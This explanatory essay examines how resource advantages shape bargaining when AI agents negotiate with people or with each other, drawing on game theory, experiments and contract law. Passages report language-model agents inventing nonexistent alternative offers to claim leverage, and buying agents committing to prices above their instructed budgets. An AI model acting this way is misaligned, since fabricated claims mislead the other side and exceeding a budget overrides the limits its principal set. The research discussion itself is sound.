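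Economists took some time to show that this reasoning holds up. In 1978, Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in 20 towns and one potential competitor in each. A price war costs the store more than sharing the market. In the last town, the store has no later competitors to deter, so it won't fight. Competitors know this, so fighting in the nineteenth town won't deter anyone either, and the same argument applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten found this argument logically correct but hard to believe.

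In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that a little doubt about the threatener's policy changes the result. To apply their idea to the threat to bill tenants for the floors, suppose the company deals with 1,000 tenants one after another, each of whom knows how it treated the earlier ones. It offers each tenant $400. If a tenant refuses, the company can either pay her $600 or spend $100 to carry out its threat, which leaves her with $200. There is a 1% chance that the company has a policy of always carrying out the threat.

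The last tenant should accept only if she thinks the company is more than 50% likely to have that policy, since a flexible company would have no further use for its reputation. The second-to-last should accept if the probability is above 25%, because a flexible company might carry out the threat against her to impress the last tenant. The required probability halves with each earlier tenant. For the seventh-to-last it is 0.5<sup>7</sup>, or about 0.8%, which is below 1%, so she and all 993 tenants before her accept the $400.

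The company saves $200 on each of them, almost $200,000 in total, without ever carrying out the threat against them. In a single dispute, a 1% suspicion would not have helped the company. AI agents make such a policy easier to keep because they can apply the same instructions to every tenant, whereas a sympathetic clerk might make exceptions.

### What makes stubbornness less believable

The chain-store argument depends on tenants knowing what happened to other tenants. If they can't find out, each has to judge the company's threat as if hers were the only dispute, and a 1% suspicion won't make her accept. Schelling similarly argued that staking a reputation on a demand works only if other people can see both the original demand and the final deal.

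A company's record of refusals doesn't always convince the other side that it will never give in. Some companies may hold out for a long time and then give in to anyone who is still there. Fanning and Wolitzky report that if such companies are more common than ones that never give in, the other side will wait, hoping it faces one that eventually will.

Better alternatives can also make a tough reputation useless. Suppose the tenant and the company were equally patient, so that they would normally split the deposit evenly, and each could get $300 by going to court. Neither would accept the $240 left after the other demanded 80%. Each would go to court if convinced that the other would not compromise, so neither gains by seeming unwilling to. Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel showed in 2002 that both would stop pretending and settle on the usual terms at once.

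This protection disappears if the stronger side asks for a little less. A demand of 70% would leave the tenant $360, which is more than she could get in court. In experiments, having alternatives made people copy aggressive demands less often, but people also walked out of too many negotiations that could have ended in a better deal.

Stubbornness can cause long delays and failed talks even in a market where firms and workers can leave and find new partners, as Atakan and Ekmekci (2014) describe in *Bargaining and Reputation in Search Markets*. In Fanning (2022), *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture*, a seller who might be immovable faces a buyer who can go elsewhere. When immovable bargainers are very rare, the buyer almost immediately accepts the seller's price or leaves, and sometimes leaves even though both would have gained from a deal.

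A company's reputation for refusing to give in can hurt it when the people it bargains with share their results. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser model a company that bargains with two people at once, where everyone sees who gives in and any of the three may be a party that never does. The company has a single reputation, so giving in to one person reveals that it would also give in to the other. The company never does better in this setting than it would in two separate disputes.

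If one of the two people is more likely to be immovable than the other person or the company, that person can wait at first while the company bargains with the weaker one. When the company's reputation for being immovable lies between theirs, the company and the stronger person both end up worse off. The weaker person benefits, especially if the company has more money at stake in its dispute with the stronger one. A tenant with little bargaining power could therefore gain when a tougher neighbor is in a bigger dispute with the same landlord. This differs from the chain-store example partly because the individuals can be immovable too.

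Confidentiality clauses may not solve the company's problem, even if they let it publicize its refusals and hide its concessions. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser also consider what happens if outsiders learn only that a dispute has ended, and not who gave in. The agreement alone suggests that the company may be flexible, and this can force it to give in immediately in the other dispute.

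## How people bargain when the opponent is a machine

A tenant who would rather get nothing than accept an insulting offer is hard to exploit. Even if the company has more money and patience, it has to offer her more than $100 of the $1,200 deposit if it expects her to reject that amount out of anger. Rubinstein's model leaves out such refusals, but they help explain why strong players in the laboratory often settle for less than they could get in theory. A company would gain a lot if people stopped rejecting insulting offers when they dealt with software.

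### Refusing an unfair offer

Economists measure this willingness with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept even a single cent, but people often refuse offers below 20% of the total. Proposers offer around 40% on average.

In 2003, Alan Sanfey and colleagues had 19 volunteers play the ultimatum game over $10, sometimes against people and sometimes against a computer. The volunteers accepted unfair offers more often from the computer. A common explanation is that people refuse unfair offers to punish whoever made them, and there is little point in punishing a computer. TechRound describes an experiment with a similar result, in which 49.2% of people accepted ten cents from a supposed AI, compared with 37.5% from a human.

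A gap of that size could affect what a company offers. Suppose the company can make the tenant only one offer, both get nothing if she refuses, and she would certainly accept half. An even split gives the company $600. If it offers $120, it keeps $1,080 when she accepts, so the low offer pays better only if the chance that she accepts is above 56%. The low offer is worth an average of $405 to the company at an acceptance rate of 37.5%, and $531 at 49.2%. Offering half is still better, but not by much, and a tenant may well accept $120 more readily than a volunteer accepts ten cents.

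Other experiments don't show the same gap. *Ultimatum Bargaining* (Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues) found that people generally treated human and algorithmic opponents alike, whether the algorithm imitated people or maximized its own gains. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) cites two other experiments. In a 2025 experiment by Borthakur and colleagues, people playing repeated games refused unfavorable offers from an AI more often than comparable offers from humans, the opposite of Sanfey's result. In a 2022 experiment by Erlei and colleagues, many responders preferred a human opponent even when that cost them money. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) says the evidence is mixed on whether people negotiate differently with AI.

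### Three rounds of offers against GPT-5.4

Most of these games end after a single offer, whereas the tenant can refuse and propose something else. In March 2026, at the University of Osaka, Fu, Hanaki and Wang ran an experiment closer to her situation. Each of the 78 participants, all students, played ten rounds of bargaining with an opponent over how to divide 100 points. Player 1 made an offer, Player 2 could refuse it and make a counteroffer, and Player 1 could refuse that and make a final offer. If Player 2 refused the final offer, both got nothing.

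With each refusal, Player 1's points kept 60% of their value and Player 2's kept 40%. Selfish players would reason backward from the last offer, when Player 1 could demand all 100 points. One stage earlier, those 100 points would be worth 60 to Player 1, so Player 2 would have to offer 60 and could keep 40. At the start, those 40 points would be worth 16 to Player 2, so Player 1 should open by offering 16.

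The researchers split the participants into three groups of 26. People in the first group played each other. The second group played OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and the researchers told its members that the AI's points would not affect anyone's pay. The third group also played GPT-5.4, but each person had a 50% chance of being paid what an AI agent had earned against somebody else instead of their own earnings. Taking points from the AI could therefore cost another participant money.

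| | Human opponent | AI opponent | AI whose earnings could go to a participant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average opening offer that people made | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of opening offers below 50 that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| People's average payoff as Player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| People's average payoff as Player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

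In this experiment, almost nobody opened with an offer as low as 16, but people pressed their advantage harder against the AI than against each other. They offered it less, and proposed an even split to it 9 times out of 130, compared with 27 times to humans. Those who moved first earned about five points more against the AI than against a person.

People also refused the machine's unfair offers about as often as they refused a person's. This suggests that people still use refusal, their main defence, against software, but GPT-5.4's offers hardly tested this. The AI opened with 40 points in 253 of its 260 offers, which is less than half but far more than the best offer in theory. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many people would have refused 16.

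The experiment does show that some people will give up points to reject an offer from software. A Player 2 who turned down 40 points could not gain by it, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 in the next stage. About one person in seven refused anyway, although the AI had no use for the points.

That resistance faded with practice. In the last five rounds, people accepted nearly all of the AI's unfair offers, while those who faced humans were significantly less likely to accept. Fu and colleagues suggest that people increasingly saw a human's low offer as intentional and an AI's as nobody's fault. Consistent with this, participants who faced the AI reported less anger and disappointment, and those who faced people were more likely to say they had retaliated. Participants may also simply have learned that refusing 40 points never benefited them.

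People refused least when the AI's earnings could go to another participant, even though their own points counted only half the time, so they lost less on average by refusing. Companies may be able to use this, since an agent that mentions an apartment's elderly owners might meet less resistance than one that speaks for a property company. But the result comes from students who were thinking of other students, and a tenant may have no such sympathy for a firm with thousands of apartments.

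GPT-5.4 also gave up points to reject unfair offers. When it played as Player 2 against people and its points went to nobody, it refused 17% of opening offers below 50. It then proposed to keep an average of 42 points, worth about 17 after the delay. In every case, its counteroffer would have left it with less than the offer it had just refused. The researchers had given it only the rules of the game. A company would presumably also give its agent a strategy, and could tell it not to give up money for the sake of fairness.

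### Players who only seemed to be machines

Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri (2026), in *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining*, separated the effect of labelling an opponent as AI from the effect of how an AI behaves. They recruited 2,234 people in the United States to bargain online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but every player was a person. Players didn't know which label the others saw for them.

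In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned £0.725 a round, about 18% less than the £0.879 earned by players labelled human. Their opponents made them lower opening offers. Human-labelled players who faced one opponent of each kind offered 3.3 points to the one labelled human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI, and AI-labelled players behaved similarly.

The label had no effect on a player's skill, incentives or options, but it changed how the other two players treated that player. It made exclusion somewhat more likely, with AI-labelled players part of the final deal in 83.5% of rounds, compared with 88.2% for the others. About 71% of the total gap in earnings came from the terms of the deals. When AI-labelled players were included, they received £0.87 on average, compared with £1.00 for human-labelled players. There was no clear sign that the gap closed over the ten rounds.

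This is evidence that being a machine is not in itself an advantage in bargaining. An AI agent may gain from its low costs or its skill, but its opponents' attitudes seem to work against it. The size of the penalty may be different in the tenant's case. In a group of three, players can threaten to leave someone out, which can worsen that person's terms even when all three agree, but the tenant can't choose a different company to return her deposit.

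The penalty could also fall on individuals who use their own agents. Some groups in the experiment read that the AI acted independently, and others that it represented a human. The gap was £0.160 a round in the first case and £0.148 in the second, a difference too small to show that representing a person helps. Fu and colleagues cite a similar 2025 finding by Dvorak and colleagues that people offer less when a language model decides for the other side. A tenant who sends an agent to deal with a human clerk may save hours but get a worse opening offer.

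### When the machine seems to know better

In experiments that look more like commerce, people sometimes defer to a machine. Shen and Jin found in 2024 that consumers who haggled with an algorithm moved their counteroffers less than those who haggled with a person, because they assumed the algorithm's price was more accurate and better informed. Fu and colleagues found that this was especially true of people from poorer backgrounds. A property company's agent might benefit in the same way by presenting $400 as a calculated figure. The tenant's wealth would then matter in a way that none of the bargaining formulas include.

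Chen and Huang (2026) had people play retailers who negotiated a wholesale price and quantity with a supplier run by a language model. In most versions of the experiment, the results resembled those between two humans. According to Fu and colleagues' summary, the AI suppliers got higher prices and a larger share of the surplus only when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides were limited to structured offers.

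One reading is that people concede more to a machine when they are the ones who could lose money and they can't argue their case. The result may also depend on how the researchers set up the supplier. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, note that Chen and Huang's AI suppliers needed outside guidance on their reservation values to bargain stably.

### What happened when AI called debtors

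The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a Chinese online lender that used both human and AI callers. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) studied its calls to borrowers who had missed a payment between 2021 and 2022, and followed repayments until the end of 2023. The AI callers were much simpler than today's agents. They spoke in an obviously synthetic voice, sorted each reply into one of seven categories and answered from a script. They warned of late fees and damaged credit, and tried to get the borrower to promise to pay.

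The lender left nearly all debts of up to 300 yuan (about $42) with the AI permanently, while people took over larger ones within six days. Borrowers just below and just above that line were very similar, so the difference in what they repaid shows the effect of the caller. After 30 days, the AI had collected less than the human callers, and the gap was 9% of the overdue amount. After a year, the gap was still about 5%.

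The lender also ran a randomized experiment with larger debts. AI called half of the borrowers for the first four days before people took over, and people called the other half from the start. After four days, the AI had collected less than the human callers, by 12% of the overdue amount. Human callers then closed most of the gap, but 0.7% remained a year later. Borrowers the AI had called first were also one to two percentage points more likely to miss each of their next twelve payments. When an inexperienced person made the first call, the effect on repayment mostly wore off. Those callers also did much better than the AI.

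The first day's calls suggest why the AI did worse. Borrowers who answered a call from the AI were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds than those who answered a call from a person, but they were 21 percentage points less likely to promise to pay and 18 points less likely to pay that day. Promises to the AI also seemed less binding. Borrowers who made a promise to a person were 25 points more likely to pay by the end of the day than those who made none, compared with 13 points for promises to the AI. Borrowers chose whether to promise, so these figures don't prove that promising caused them to pay.

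A debt collector relies on embarrassment and obligation, and people seem to feel less of both with a machine. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* describes a study across eleven European countries in which participants read a script of a collection call from either a person or an AI, and felt less judged by the AI. With a machine, people have less reason to refuse out of anger or comply out of shame, which may explain why they can be easier for software to exploit in an ultimatum game but harder for it to pressure on the phone.

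Part of the gap had simpler causes. On the first day, human callers made 29% more calls to each borrower. Choi and colleagues estimate that the longer time between the AI's calls explains less than two points of a nine-point difference. Human callers also called borrowers' parents and colleagues more often, which added to the gap until April 2022, when the lender stopped such calls during the first days a payment was late.

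The AI's advantage was persistence. People gradually stopped calling about old debts, while the AI called nearly twice a day for a year and closed part of the gap with them over those months. This is the closest field evidence to a test of an agent that can continue at almost no cost, but it is weak because the lender didn't vary how long the AI kept calling and passed some of the small debts to human collectors after day 25. Even after subtracting the callers' salaries, the AI only matched people on the smaller debts and did worse on the rest.

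Newer agents can hold a much better conversation, so the gap may have narrowed, but they aren't always allowed to speak freely. *Following the Flow the Law Requires* (Pornpichitsuwan, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn, 2026) describes a Thai debt collection agent that is built on a language model but can speak only approved sentences, because the law dictates much of what a collector must say. *Debt Collection Negotiations with Large Language Models* (2025) reported that language models conceded too much to debtors compared with human negotiators, though those models are now old and a company can instruct its agent to concede less.

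AI may also help collectors without talking to anyone. In a Dutch field experiment by Zhou and Wang, an algorithm that chose which debtors to call achieved higher repayment with fewer calls than human collection officers, according to the abstract reproduced in Boltz (2024), *Law Review (Economics)*.

### An experiment with unequal resources

None of these experiments varied the agent's budget, its delay cost or its ability to absorb a loss against a human opponent. In the Osaka experiment, a player's patience depended on whether they moved first, regardless of whether they were a person or the AI. All the players in Godazgar and colleagues' groups had the same resources. The Chinese lender was far richer than its borrowers, but the gap was the same whether a person or an AI made the call. Chen and Huang came closest. In some versions of their experiment, the human retailer carried the risk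 of unsold stock, but this concerned the person's exposure to loss rather than the machine's.

Nobody knows whether a person gives in sooner to an agent that can obviously wait forever. This gap matters because, when AI agents bargained with each other in Liang and Xu's simulations, the patience levels in their instructions accounted for 90% of the explained variation in how they split the surplus.

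An experiment could test this by having four groups of participants bargain over $20. Each participant would lose $1 of their own money for every offer they refused. The opponent would be either an AI agent or a person. Each refusal would also cost the opponent either $1 or 5 cents, and the participant would know which. In all four groups, the opponent would first offer $4 and then follow the same fixed plan for concessions. A third person would keep the opponent's earnings, so that refusing always hurt somebody. Vaccaro and Curhan point out that human negotiators would struggle to stick to such a plan, so the human opponents would have to send prepared messages.

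The experiment would mainly measure how often people refused the $4. If they refused it less often from the opponent with the 5-cent cost, the resource advantage would help the stronger side even before that side had used it. Comparing this effect between the AI and human groups would show whether people find a patient machine more discouraging than a patient person. If roughly 30% refused the offer, the experiment would need about 2,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-percentage-point difference between the two effects. That is 33 times as many as in Osaka, but not many more than Godazgar and colleagues recruited.

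Further versions could change the other resources one at a time. The opponent might be able to afford three refusals or a hundred. The third person might start with $5 or $500, to vary how much a failed deal hurts. Some participants could have the right to quit, which protected weak players well in Weg and Zwick's games against people.

The tone of the messages would be worth varying too. Vaccaro and Curhan cite a 2006 study in which anger won concessions only from people with poor alternatives, and it isn't known whether angry messages from a machine have the same effect. At least some participants should have very little savings and bargain over a sum they need.

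## Whether AI agents exploit an advantage

A company's money and ability to wait improve its terms only if its AI agent uses them. The agent has no savings and loses nothing by waiting, so it learns how strong the company's position is from the company's instructions or the software built around it. Even when told it has the stronger position, a language model may bargain as if it didn't.

### Telling an agent that it is strong

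In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The seller valued it at $225,000 and the buyer at $235,000, which left $10,000 to divide. Neither knew the other's valuation. Each of four models bargained against a copy of itself 100 times. People in an earlier experiment with the same house had settled at a median of $230,000, halfway between the two valuations. Two of the models settled at a median of $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000. Selling agents often revealed their lowest price early, despite instructions not to.

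The researchers then rewrote the instructions to make one or both sides strong or weak. A strong side had a good alternative and little time pressure, and a weak side had a poor alternative and a lot of time pressure. These were the median prices when only one side's position changed and the models also had a description of the house and of recent sales nearby:

| | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1-nano | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini |
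| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $226,300 |
| Weak seller | $232,500 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Strong buyer | $230,000 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $235,000 |
| Weak buyer | $233,800 | $235,000 | $225,000 | $233,800 |

A strong seller should get a higher price than a weak one, but none of the models managed this. With o4-mini, the weak seller took the whole $10,000 and the strong one only $1,300. As a buyer, GPT-4.1-mini did gain more when it was strong ($5,000) than when it was weak ($1,200). Overall, the models tended to concede more when they were strong.

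GPT-4.1-nano was a partial exception. It held its position more firmly when it was strong, although this made no difference to its median price. When the researchers removed the description of the house, it instead held its position more firmly when it was weak.

One likely reason for these results is that the models fixed on a number, usually one end of the range, and steered toward it regardless of the rest of their instructions. The pressure was also only described to the models, so a model that was told it had little time lost nothing by taking longer.

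Shah and colleagues conclude that better models don't negotiate better, but their experiment provides only limited support for that claim. The four models they tested were small, cheap OpenAI models that are now long out of date. A company with thousands of disputes could easily afford a more capable model.

The models also sometimes made up leverage. In the basic version of the sale, o4-mini invented an alternative offer in 7% of its negotiations, compared with 3% for people. The tenant in the deposit case therefore can't assume that an agent's claims about its position are true, even if the company never told it to lie.

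### Patience as a setting

A newer and much larger study found that agents respond strongly when one side has the advantage of losing less from delay. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between agents built on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who didn't. The instructions gave both sides' discount factors, which measure how well a deal holds its value over time, and these explained most of the variation in the split.

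Patience mattered much more in Liang and Xu's study than in the house experiment, and either of two differences could explain why. Liang and Xu wrote patience into the payoff formulas as a number, whereas the house experiment only described time pressure. They also used more recent models, including GPT-5.2. We can't tell from these two studies which difference was responsible.

A company also doesn't have to give its agent an honest figure for the cost of delay. Liang and Xu distinguish *economic patience*, what delay really costs the principal, from *strategic patience*, the discount factor in the agent's instructions. The two are hard to separate in a human bargainer, because a person who needs the money on Friday usually lets it show, but a company can set an agent's strategic patience directly.

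In Rubinstein's model, an impatient party has the most to gain from exaggerating its patience. The tenant gets $109 of the $1,200 deposit with her true discount factor of 0.99. She would get about $600 if her agent bargained at 0.999, like the company's, and the company's agent took that figure as true. The company could respond by setting its own agent to 0.9999. If the tenant's agent had stayed at 0.99, that exaggeration would have gained the company $97, reducing her share from $109 to $12.

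However, the other side has to believe the figure. In the experiment, both agents knew both discount factors because the researchers supplied them. A property company would have no reason to take the tenant's word for it.

Overstating a principal's patience to an agent can also leave the principal worse off. The agents took almost three rounds on average to agree, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical solution. When later payments were worth less, this delay used up 21% to 34% of the largest possible gain. An agent that thinks its principal is very patient could hold out for an extra $50 while the principal loses $100 by waiting. The best patience setting in the experiment depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling, so making an agent as patient as possible isn't always best.

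Companies can also control the form of the conversation. When Liang and Xu allowed only numerical offers, the buyer's share rose from 41.9% to 51.3% in negotiations between copies of OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, while outcomes shifted toward the seller with Google's better models. A company could test both a chat window and a form that accepts only an amount, then use whichever got it better terms.

### Aggressive offers

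One experiment seems at first to show that greedy players earn more. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) recruited 216 people to trade colored chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other color, drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar, so players could gain by swapping chips they valued less for chips they valued more. Each player proposed three trades.

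The researchers then replayed the same games with language models and with *Bayesian agents*, programs that estimate how much the other players value each color, revise the estimates after every acceptance or refusal, and propose the trade with the highest expected gain for themselves. The other players often refused these greedy proposals, but groups of Bayesian agents still achieved 74% to 80% of the largest possible total gain. In the version with three colors, people achieved 59% and the language models up to 62%. The language models proposed cautious trades that other language models usually accepted.

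However, each kind of player traded only with its own kind, so the 80% is what a group of Bayesian agents gained together, none of it from people. The program also assumes that others will accept any trade that leaves them even slightly better off. That is a good assumption about another copy of the program, but not about people, who often refuse unfair offers.

A Bayesian agent would also misread an angry refusal. It doesn't account for anger, so it would infer that the other player wouldn't have gained from the trade, and would probably propose a more generous one next time. Someone who refused a few greedy trades on principle could therefore get better terms, though with only three proposals each, there would be little time for this to work.

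### Whether ruthlessness pays

The largest test of bargaining styles is the MIT competition mentioned earlier in connection with prompt injection. The 286 participants wrote instructions for agents, which then held 182,812 negotiations with each other. Colliander (2026) reports in *AI ska förhandla din lön* that, according to MIT Sloan, warm and empathetic agents consistently did better than cold and ruthless ones. The warm agents reached more agreements and were better at finding deals that increased the total gain.

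Dominant agents, which pressed their own position hard, tended to get a larger share of whatever there was to divide. But they also tended to have longer conversations, and longer conversations ended in deadlock more often. Competitors wrote their own agents' instructions, so skilled competitors may have both made their agents warmer and prepared them better in other ways.

Whether dominance is worth the extra deadlocks depends on what happens when a negotiation fails. In an invented example, a dominant agent wins the company $1,000 of the deposit when it reaches a deal but fails 40% of the time, while a warm agent wins $700 and fails 5% of the time. If a third party holds the money and neither side gets it after a failure, the dominant agent wins an average of $600 per negotiation and the warm agent $665.

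If the company instead holds the deposit and keeps it when the talks fail, the dominant agent earns $1,080 and the warm one $725. The competition included scenarios such as job contracts and leases, where both sides usually need a deal to gain anything. Warmth may be much less profitable for an insurer with an unpaid claim or a landlord that already holds the deposit.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested ruthlessness more directly in a market for books. Employees at six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted briefly with the AI model Claude about what they liked to read, and sent a Claude agent to trade for them. According to Colliander, 201 people took part. Half the agents had instructions to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone got a book they liked. The ruthless agents did better by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1.

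The ruthless agents had ample opportunity to take advantage of the others. 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价？* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report, explains that some cooperative agents knowingly accepted books lower on their person's list so that every agent could get one. With so many obliging partners, the ruthless agents' gain of 0.02 is very small, and it might have been even smaller if every agent had been ruthless.

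The agents' lack of information may have limited what any style of bargaining could achieve, because haggling harder doesn't help an agent that is after the wrong book. Participants had also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agents understood their preferences. After the chat, an agent put two books in the same order as its person 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortfall to what the agents didn't know about their people.

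The participants were colleagues trading books they had been willing to give away, and the worst outcome was getting a dull book to read over the summer. A ruthless agent had little to threaten a coworker with, whereas it could threaten a debtor's credit record. The result is good evidence that an aggressive tone adds little when neither side can hurt the other.

### Money that buys a better model

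In *Project Swap*, Anthropic also re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Colliander, replacing its cheapest model, Haiku, with the more powerful Opus improved an agent's result six times as much as ruthless instructions did. That improvement would be about 0.12 on the same scale. A party with more money may therefore gain more by buying a better model than by telling a cheap one to be tough.

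The best evidence measured in dollars comes from an earlier experiment, Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), in which 69 employees in San Francisco let Claude agents buy and sell belongings for them. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents bargained in ordinary language without checking back with the employees. In the market where deals were binding, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods.

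The researchers also ran three markets whose deals nobody carried out. In two of these, each participant had an even chance of getting an agent based on Haiku 4.5 instead of Opus 4.5, which was then Anthropic's best model. For the same item, a seller with Opus got $2.68 more on average than a seller with Haiku, and a buyer with Opus paid $2.45 less. These differences were about 13% and 12% of the average price, which was $20.05. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when the seller's agent was Haiku and $65 when it was Opus.

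Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers, but this $5.55 difference is probably larger than the effect of the buyer's model because the sales involved different goods. For identical items, the estimated effect was only $2.45. Even that could be somewhat too high, because the agents chose their own trading partners and Opus may have been better at spotting good opportunities.

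People with the weaker agent didn't notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06 on average, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. The survey showed them the results of all four markets, but not which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 those with Haiku. With so few people, this difference could easily be due to chance.

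People usually notice a resource advantage when it takes the form of delay or a threat. But if the company's agent is better at bargaining than the tenant's, she might accept $450 when a stronger agent would have got her $500, and still feel fairly treated. A real tenant would also see only one settlement, rather than all four.

Tough instructions had little effect on prices in this experiment either. Anthropic had Claude read the interviews and identify the participants who wanted an aggressive agent. Their goods sold for about $6 more, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher. Once the researchers allowed for this, the difference fell to about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who wanted an aggressive agent didn't pay less. The agents weren't ignoring their instructions, since one told to talk like a weary cowboy did so throughout. But participants chose their own instructions,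 and an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect.

A more powerful model doesn't always get better terms when the two sides use models from different companies. Among OpenAI's models, Liang and Xu found that the more powerful buyer did better. Against a GPT-5.2 seller, a GPT-5.2 buyer got 37.9% of the surplus and a buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini got 35.2%. But the most capable model from Alibaba's Qwen family kept only 27% when it sold to models from other providers, while Google's Gemini kept 48%.

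Whether buyers or sellers did better also depended on the model's provider. When two copies of the same model bargained, the buyer's average share was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Qwen's. A model that works well for a company that always buys could therefore be a poor choice for a seller.

More capable models reliably avoided bad mistakes. The weakest models in the study accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and zero for the best. Stronger models took slightly more rounds to agree but found deals with a larger total gain.

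*The Automated but Risky Game*, the paper by Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues that reported the 2% loss for buyers with weak agents, found similar failures in simulated consumer purchases. Some buying agents agreed to pay more than the budget in their instructions. A budget is therefore a reliable limit only if something besides the agent enforces it, such as a payment system that blocks any amount above $400. Without that enforcement, the tenant's agent could commit her to spending money she doesn't have.

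Money may help most when it is spent on tests. A company could pay $2,000 to find out which model and instructions do best against tenants and spread the cost over 1,000 disputes, but a tenant with only one dispute can't spread the cost. The tenant could still use the results if somebody published them or a tenants' group paid for the tests.

Colliander reports that Michelle Vaccaro, who ran the MIT competition, thinks powerful models could either give negotiating skill to people who could never afford a representative or widen the gap if the best models go mainly to the richest people. In *Project Deal*, 46% of the participants said they would pay for an agent like theirs. But they worked for an AI company, so their interest is little evidence of what a tenant with $500 in savings could afford.

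### What a larger budget would add

None of the experiments by Anthropic, Shah and colleagues, Liang and Xu or Qian and colleagues gave one side more money to spend on negotiating. Everyone in *Project Deal* had $100, and the players in the chip game started with equal numbers of chips. The results show the effects of using a better model, giving agents different instructions, and describing them as strong or patient. A real difference in budget could have quite different effects, because it determines which side has to stop negotiating first.

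An agent needs very little skill to exploit such a difference. A program that writes to the tenant every Monday, asks for another document and never raises its offer doesn't have to understand alternatives or time pressure. Her $400 runs out after ten weeks whether the agent acts warmly or ruthlessly, and whether it runs on Haiku or Opus. Small models wasted their leverage in the house sale, but this is reassuring only for negotiations that end quickly.

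A language model could even undo the company's advantage by conceding. If it raises its offer after two sad messages, people will stop believing that the company will never give in. The company can prevent this by setting the limit in the software, so that no offer above $400 goes out without a manager's approval. Liang and Xu left out such controls to see how the models behave on their own. Commercial agents often have these controls, so they may be much harder to talk into a concession than the agents in these experiments.

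*The Automated but Risky Game* comes closer to testing wealth, since it gave buying agents different purchase budgets. Agents with generous budgets tended to stop haggling early and sometimes paid more than the retail price. A rich buyer might therefore do better not to tell the agent how much it can spend. But a larger purchase budget doesn't let a buyer outlast a seller, as money for the dispute itself could.

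Researchers could test directly whether agents exploit an advantage by giving each one an account, deducting a fee for every message, and stopping the agent automatically when its account is empty. One agent might start with enough for ten messages and the other with enough for a thousand. In some pairs, each agent would know both balances, and in others only its own. If the richer agent got better terms only when both balances were visible, the advantage would come from intimidation. If it also got better terms when the balances were hidden, it would probably be outlasting its opponent.

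The stakes would have to be higher than in Anthropic's markets, where half the goods sold for $12 or less. The traders would also meet again at work, unlike a property company and its former tenant. One participant in *Project Deal* asked for a friendly agent because he wanted coworkers to think of him "as nice and not a haggler". Anthropic points out that it didn't make the market especially competitive, and that agents working for corporations might have very different incentives.

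## What contract and consumer law forbid

Contract law normally allows a company to use its stronger position to get a better deal. Courts rarely cancel an agreement only because one side had more money, time or advice, since doing so would undo most contracts with banks, insurers and large landlords. The weaker party has to show something more, such as an improper threat or grossly unfair terms. Consumer law also lets a regulator punish a company for how it treats people in general, even if none of them asks a court to cancel a deal.

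Lawmakers and judges developed most of these rules for human negotiators. The rules cover AI agents too, but some depend on what a person knew or intended, which is hard to establish when software did the bargaining.

### Threats that let a person cancel a contract

In law, *duress* is pressure that makes an agreement invalid. American courts often follow the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under section 175, a person can cancel a contract if the other side's improper threat led her to agree and left her no reasonable alternative.

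Under Section 176, a threat to commit a crime or a tort (a civil wrong such as trespass), to sue in bad faith, or to have someone prosecuted is improper whatever the terms of the deal. So is a threat that breaches the duty of good faith under an existing contract between the two sides. Most other threats are improper only if the deal is also unfair. An example is a threat to do something that would harm the other party without significantly benefiting the person making the threat.

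The threat to bill the tenant for floors she didn't damage fits that description, since it would cost her $400 and the company $100. This difference makes the threat useful to the company in Nash's model, and it also helps make the threat improper under section 176.

The tenant would find it harder to show that she had no reasonable alternative, because judges usually think that a person who can sue has one. They make exceptions for people who can't financially survive the wait. In *Totem Marine v. Alyeska Pipeline* (1978), Totem, a small shipping company close to bankruptcy, said that Alyeska, a pipeline operator, owed it between $260,000 and $300,000. Totem settled for $97,500 and later tried to cancel the settlement. The Alaska Supreme Court let the case go to trial because there was evidence that Alyeska had deliberately withheld money it knew it owed. Like Totem, the tenant would be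 accepting about a third of her claim if she took $400.

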